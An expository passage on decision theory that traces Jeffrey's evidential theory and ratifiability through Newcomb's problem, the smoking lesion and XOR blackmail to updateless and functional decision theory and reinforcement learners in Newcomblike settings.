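Skyrms used a different example to argue that EDT and CDT don't always agree by the end of deliberation. A nice demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and, if the prediction is correct, rewards her with 1 unit for Act 1 or 2 units for Act 2. She is certain that the demon is right, and at the start she is 90 per cent sure that she will choose Act 1. Then V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, while U is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2.

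Here the correlation between prediction and act cannot fade, because the agent gives zero probability to a mismatch. If she later raised that probability, a bettor could exploit her by taking from her, at no charge, a bet that pays $1 on a mismatch and selling it back once she thought it was worth something. So V stays at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 throughout. If she settles on Act 1, U becomes 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2, and the two theories rank the acts in opposite orders when she chooses. Skyrms concluded that no coherent process of deliberation in which conditional probabilities change continuously brings the two theories into agreement from *every* coherent starting point. He allowed that a follower of Jeffrey might refuse to count the starting beliefs in this example as rational. Both acts are ratifiable, so ratifiability does not settle the matter.

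Newcomb's problem is easier for Jeffrey under strong assumptions about self-knowledge. Skyrms proved that an agent who knows that she will maximise U, and knows how she would break ties, is sure in advance that she will do something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem she is therefore sure that she will take both boxes. Taking one box has probability zero, so the conditional probabilities in V(one box) are undefined and EDT does not wrongly recommend taking one box. But this agent already follows CDT, so the result does little to help someone who hoped to do without CDT.

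In one decision problem, a mean demon predicts the agent's act and punishes her if the prediction is correct, by 50 units for Act 1 and 100 for Act 2. Whichever act she decides on, she will expect the other to go unpunished, so neither is ratifiable. Jeffrey guessed that only an agent with pathological beliefs or desires could face such a problem. Rabinowicz found this baffling, because Gibbard and Harper had described a similar case in 1978. The 2014 blog post *Back to ratificationism?* criticizes rules that require a ratifiable option for giving no advice here, though it adds that every existing decision theory gives no advice on some problems.

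Tossing a coin might help, unless the demon can predict the toss or tossing the coin lowers the agent's utility too much. Skyrms thought that otherwise an agent who sees that she has no ratifiable option may as well choose the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regret. If she assigns a probability of 2/3 to Act 1 and 1/3 to Act 2, both acts have an expected utility of about −33. These are the only probabilities at which she can know that she will maximise expected utility without knowing which act she will choose.

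Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as an answer to Newcomb's problem, but others kept the concept. Joyce reports in his encyclopedia entry that many causal decision theorists added it to their theories, and that the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin revived it in 2006 as "personal equilibrium". Skyrms found it in the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1987 argument about what rational players will do when their rationality is common knowledge.

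### Whether Newcomb problems are decisions

In papers of 1988 and 1993, Jeffrey recast ratifiability but still treated Newcomb problems as decisions. He later argued in *Decision* that they are not decision problems. Joyce says Jeffrey took the same view in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), which he was finishing when he died.

The argument depends on a test for whether someone treats one thing as a cause of another. Take a student who gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. Those two figures stay the same as she becomes surer that she will study, but her probability that she studied, given that she passes, rises from 0.75 when she is evenly divided to about 0.96 when she is 90 per cent sure of studying. Jeffrey, following a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, proposed that this difference identifies the cause. If a person sees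 A as promoting B, her probabilities for B given A and given not-A stay fixed while her probability for A varies. In a real decision the acts must pass this test, so her probabilities for the states change only because her probabilities for the acts change. The test refers only to how probabilities move, so Jeffrey could continue to keep causal notions out of the theory.

He applied it to a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis. She thinks that 90 per cent of people with the bad variant keep smoking, against 50 per cent of people with the good one. Cancer strikes 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, whether they smoke or not. She puts her own chance of having the bad variant at 0.3. Then

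P(cancer | continue) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.093

P(cancer | quit) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.025

Let a life without cancer be worth 100 if she smokes and 95 if she quits, and a life with cancer 1 and 0. These values reproduce the differences that Jeffrey reports:

| What she knows about her gene | P(cancer), continue | P(cancer), quit | V(continue) − V(quit) |
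|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.093 | 0.025 | −1.8 |
| She has the bad variant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| She has the good variant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

Quitting looks better while the smoker does not know which variant of the gene she has, but continuing would look better whichever one she learned she had. The figures 0.093 and 0.025 also fail Jeffrey's test, because both move to 0.2 or both to 0.01 as she becomes surer of her variant. Only the probabilities given the gene stay fixed, so she treats her gene as the cause and her smoking as one of its effects.

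Her probability of continuing starts at 0.62 and can move only to 0.9 or to 0.5 as she learns which variant she has. Since neither figure is near 0 or 1, Jeffrey concluded that neither quitting nor continuing is an option for her. She faces a gamble in which her genes set the odds on smoking at 9:1 or 1:1. In such a case, he wrote, you are "not so much trying to make your mind up" as finding out how it is already made up. He thought anyone who had "quit" several times would recognise the condition. She can still prefer to find herself smoking, and Jeffrey thought this the wiser preference, though he granted that quitting would be better news.

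Newcomb's problem is harder to treat in this way, because anyone can take either one box or both. Jeffrey objects that the story supplies too much information. Suppose the agent is told that the opaque box is empty for nine in ten of those who take both boxes and for one in ten of those who take one, and also that nine in ten of those who find it empty took both. These figures fix her probability of taking both boxes at exactly one half, so she cannot make up her mind without giving up at least one of the figures.

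Jeffrey illustrated how the figures might change by imagining that the agent and the predictor draw tickets marked "1" and "2" from the same urn, in unknown proportions. At first every proportion is equally likely, and the gap between the two conditional probabilities of the million is 1/3. As her opinion shifts towards one end of the range, the gap shrinks as 1/(t + 3), where t measures how long she has thought. The gap reaches 0.001 at t = 997, and after that taking both boxes has the higher V. If each unit of t is a thousandth of a minute, this takes about a minute. In this model the conditional probabilities are not stable enough for a genuine decision. Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, which seems to rise continuously yet returns to its starting point.

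If these cases are excluded, V stays constant during any genuine deliberation, and the 1965 rule needs no amendment. But Jeffrey then no longer had any advice for the people in them. In the 1983 edition he had wanted the like-minded prisoner to confess. He now said that such a prisoner is ignorant of what is moving her rather than undecided between two acts.

Joyce also rejected this position. He argued that a deliberating agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. When she decides to take both boxes, her decision gives her evidence about her act, and this evidence can outweigh any correlation she already knew of. So even if statistics seem to fix her chance of taking both boxes at one half, she need not accept that figure for herself. She can regard the choice as free, and the case remains a counterexample to EDT.

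This seems the right answer to the complaint about excess information, since the agent can let the share of two-boxers among people with empty boxes vary while keeping the predictor's accuracy fixed. But if she does that, her probabilities for the million given each act never change, so her problem passes Jeffrey's test and taking one box has the higher V. Jeffrey recognised this difficulty in the extreme case, where the correlation stays perfect and one box has the higher desirability until the moment of decision. He answered that such a correlation is "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". But the same difficulty arises with an imperfect predictor, for example if the agent's conditional probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

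## How later decision theories took up the dispute

In 1981 Jeffrey answered Newcomb's problem by having the agent wait until she knew her own mind and then apply the formula for V. From 2009, a group of writers working mostly outside academic philosophy proposed instead that an agent should choose from the standpoint she had before she learned anything about her situation. Jeffrey wanted the evidential rule to favour taking both boxes, but these writers think that taking one box is right, so they count Newcomb's problem in EDT's favour and look for the theory's faults elsewhere.

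### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asked how an artificial agent should choose if it can read its own source code S and has a string X recording all its memories and observations. Dai's agent considers what would follow if S, given X, returned one output rather than another. Any program that runs S on X, or runs a logically equivalent procedure, would then receive that output. The agent treats the world as such a program and returns the output with the best expected result. Philosophers and programmers now call this updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent never discards the possibilities that X rules out.

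In Newcomb's problem, a good enough prediction works like a second run of S. An agent considering one box therefore supposes that the prediction changes too, and takes one box. In the smoking gene case, the gene does not run S or anything equivalent to it, so a different output of S would not change the risk of cancer, and the agent smokes.

Counterfactual mugging, which Dai used as an example, shows how UDT differs from EDT and CDT. Vladimir Nesov had introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the online *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and sees heads. EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money, since paying now gains nothing. But if the predictor is always right, an agent that pays ends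 up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses has $100 either way. UDT therefore recommends paying, even after the coin has landed heads. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of EDT and CDT would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

Dai revised the rule in 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy rather than one output at a time. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes

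EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs. M(f, E) is the probability that the world's history would be E if the agent implemented f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The agent finds the best mapping once and then returns whatever that mapping assigns to the input it receives.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed a closely related theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They wanted a single rule that recommends both taking one box and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had thought no rational agent could consistently choose.

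To show that the cases differ, they imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments. She accepts a commitment to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, because it makes the million more likely. She declines a commitment not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads, because she would give up a pleasure without gaining any protection.

Their formal rule differs from CDT both in what the agent imagines changing and in how she uses her observations. In the version of CDT they use, the agent maximises

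E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

where "do" means that she sets her act to a and recalculates only the things that depend on it causally, and x is what she has observed. In functional decision theory (FDT), she maximises

E(V | do(F = a))

where F is the output of her decision function, given her beliefs and the observation x. She does not condition on x, as a follower of CDT does. Her observation only settles which output of the function she is setting. Everything that depends on F changes with it, including a prediction that someone made by modelling her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one correctly adds 6288 and 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other.

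With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, setting F to "one box" gives an expected $990,000 and setting it to "both boxes" gives $11,000. In their smoking case, an arterial lesion takes the place of the gene. The lesion causes cancer in 99 per cent of the people who have it, and 1 per cent of people without it get cancer. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and smoking $1,000. If the agent takes smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, EDT assigns $990,000 to abstaining and $11,000 to smoking, the same figures as before. But the lesion does not depend on F. In the formal model, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and so which of two decision functions she runs. If her probability for having the lesion is p, the expected value of smoking is higher by $1,000p, which is $500 at even odds.

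Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this example is unfair to EDT, because nobody would smoke in a population that followed EDT, and smoking therefore could not be a sign of the lesion. They agree with Eells that the agent must be strangely ignorant of her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers stop using the example. They also grant that the tickle defence and ratifiability lead EDT to recommend smoking and taking both boxes. They cite Eells's 1984 article and the 1983 edition of Jeffrey's book for these ideas, while Dai's post cites neither Eells nor Jeffrey. Any debt that Yudkowsky, Soares and Dai owe to the 1981 paper is therefore indirect.

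FDT also needs much more than Jeffrey wanted. He hoped a theory of choice could do without causal facts, but a follower of FDT needs those as well as facts about what depends on the output of a mathematical function. To consider what would happen if the output were different, she has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a method for discovering such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

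A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes illustrates the disagreement between FDT and defenders of two-boxing. When the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because agents whose procedure is to take both when they see the million would seldom see it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, such agents would earn about $11,000 on average, compared with about $990,000 for those who leave the $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), replies that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. He is asking which act is better for someone in the agent's position, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares ask which procedure makes people rich. Their standard is demanding here, because the agent must give up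 money she can see for the sake of a prediction that has already gone her way.

### XOR blackmail

If one-boxing is correct, critics of EDT need an example other than Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, hold that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but that Newcomb's problem does not show this. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a case from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

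A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter. In it, he explains that he sent it if and only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay.

Once she has the letter, she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay, so V(pay) = −1,000 and V(refuse) = −1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

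FDT and UDT reach the same verdict as CDT by comparing what she would do on receiving such a letter. Suppose that the chance of termites is 1 per cent. Then

EU(pay) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −10,000

Her policy determines in which cases the letter arrives, but not whether she has termites. Since people who pay are poorer on average, a defender of EDT cannot answer critics here by asking why they aren't rich.

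Yudkowsky and Soares add that the tickle defence does not help, because she pays "even if she has perfect self-knowledge". Ratifiability does not help either. If the predictor foresees the act itself, including any slip in carrying out a decision, then even a woman who has decided to refuse must regard paying as proof that her house is sound.

Their claim about self-knowledge holds for an infallible predictor, but such a predictor also defeats the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem. This is the perfect correlation that Jeffrey found hard to accept. Suppose instead that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and bases its predictions only on beliefs and desires that she also knows. If she has settled on refusing, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 if she has termites and 0.01 if she does not. After reading it, she should put the chance of termites at one half, whatever she then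 does. Refusing is worth −$500,000 and paying −$501,000, so she should refuse under the evidential rule.

The recommendations are as follows, with a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem and an infallible one in the blackmail case:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking gene | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| EDT without the tickle defence | One box | Quit | Pay |
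| EDT with the tickle defence | Both boxes | Smoke | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Smoke | Refuse |

In another of their examples, an agent's certainty about what she will do leads her to choose badly. She can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is sure that she will take $1, taking $100 would mean that a ray had struck her. She therefore values taking $100 at −$900, the $100 minus the price of the check-up, and the evidential rule tells her to take $1. Ratifiability does not rule this out, since deciding on $1 and deciding on $100 are both ratifiable.

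### Knowing what one's own procedure will do

Jeffrey's prisoner knew his decision before he acted on it. It is less clear whether such knowledge can screen off a prediction made by running the agent's own procedure, since the agent seems to need the procedure's output before it has finished. The researcher Abram Demski argued in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017) that it can. His agents choose probabilities for their acts, know which probabilities they have chosen, and leave every act at least a small chance so that V is defined. He also assumes that nothing influences the act except this choice and chance. The choice then screens off the act from whatever led to the choice, and EDT and CDT permit the same choices. Demski describes the proof as a version of the tickle defence.

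Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows these probabilities but cannot foresee which act chance will select. An agent who also knows the probabilities thinks the million equally likely whichever act is selected. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so her only consistent choice is to take both as often as the rules allow. If the predictor can also foresee which act chance will select, Demski's assumption fails and the correlation remains.

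Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an agent can know what her procedure will do. A follower of FDT may be almost certain that she will take one box and that it is full. But when she considers taking both, she supposes that her procedure had a different output and that the predictor therefore foresaw something else, whereas Jeffrey's agent keeps her knowledge of her decision fixed while she compares acts. Self-knowledge can therefore remove the evidence that an act provides without giving a follower of FDT any reason to take the second box.

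Demski did not welcome the verdict on Newcomb's problem. He concluded that agents should approach such cases through updateless reasoning or bargaining rather than through a better account of what would happen if they acted differently. He later added that XOR blackmail counted against the spirit of his argument, since his framework could not express it. In that problem, a homeowner who sometimes paid as an experiment would always find her house sound when she paid and infested when she refused. She would seem to learn from experience that paying prevents termites.

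In an earlier post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski had tried to repair the smoking example by removing all self-knowledge. Half the robots in a population gain 10 units from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter destroys every robot that gains from smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each destroyed robot loses 100 units. Each robot calculates with its own utilities, but the part of it that forms beliefs cannot observe them. Every robot also smokes at random on rare occasions, say 1 per cent of the time.

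Under EDT, the robots that like smoking end up smoking about 1.5 per cent of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60 per cent chance of being one the hunter will destroy, so smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50 to a robot that likes it. Abstaining is worth about the same. Under CDT, these robots smoke freely, since they face the hunter whether or not they smoke. Choosing a policy in advance does not solve this problem for EDT, because the robots were never in an earlier state of greater ignorance that would help.

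Demski admitted that this is a bad design for a robot. A reader replied to the post that the calculation is at fault, because the robot accepts that it may not like smoking but counts the pleasure of smoking as if it certainly did. This seems right, and it makes the example weaker evidence against EDT than a case in which an agent merely lacks self-knowledge.

### Learning agents and ratifiable policies

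Demski's agents know their own policies, but a program can reach a similar position through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it gets. A value-based learner estimates the average reward for each action and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied such learners where the rewards, or what happens next, can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action.

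They proved that any policy a value-based learner converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it sometimes takes is optimal given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, where x is the learner's current probability of taking one box. Taking one box then earns 1,000,000x on average, and taking both earns 1,000,000x + 1,000. Taking both has the higher estimate at every x, so a learner that converges ends up taking both, although always taking one would earn it a million. The learner needs no knowledge of itself to reach this result, because it compares the rewards of different actions under the same policy.

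Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting. Because policies can be random, they avoid the problem Jeffrey's rule had with the mean demon, who left the agent no ratifiable act. But in some problems a learner normally cannot converge to the ratifiable policy, and then it never settles on any policy. Their theorems cover only value-based learners, so they do not show that every learning program must take both boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly. Its agent, built for simple problems including Newcomb-like ones, plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of hypotheses.

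### Causal theories that turn back into EDT

Philosophers have also found that causal decision theory can turn into its rival if the agent takes her own act into account in the wrong place. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this happens to one recent version. If a theory weights each causal hypothesis K by its probability given the act, the reduction takes one line:

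Σ P(K|A) · V(A&K) = V(A)

The sum is Jeffrey's formula with the possibilities divided into Ks. Skyrms's test for ratifiability uses the same conditional probabilities but avoids this result, because it compares every act on the supposition of the same decision.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, finds a similar problem for theories that use the probabilities of conditionals. If the agent does A, then "if I were to do A, S would come about" is true exactly when S is true. So once she updates on doing A, her probability for the conditional equals P(S|A), the probability that EDT uses. A causal theorist who relies on these conditionals therefore has to explain why the agent should use the probabilities she had before updating on her act. Rabinowicz's argument about the two travellers is one attempt to explain this.
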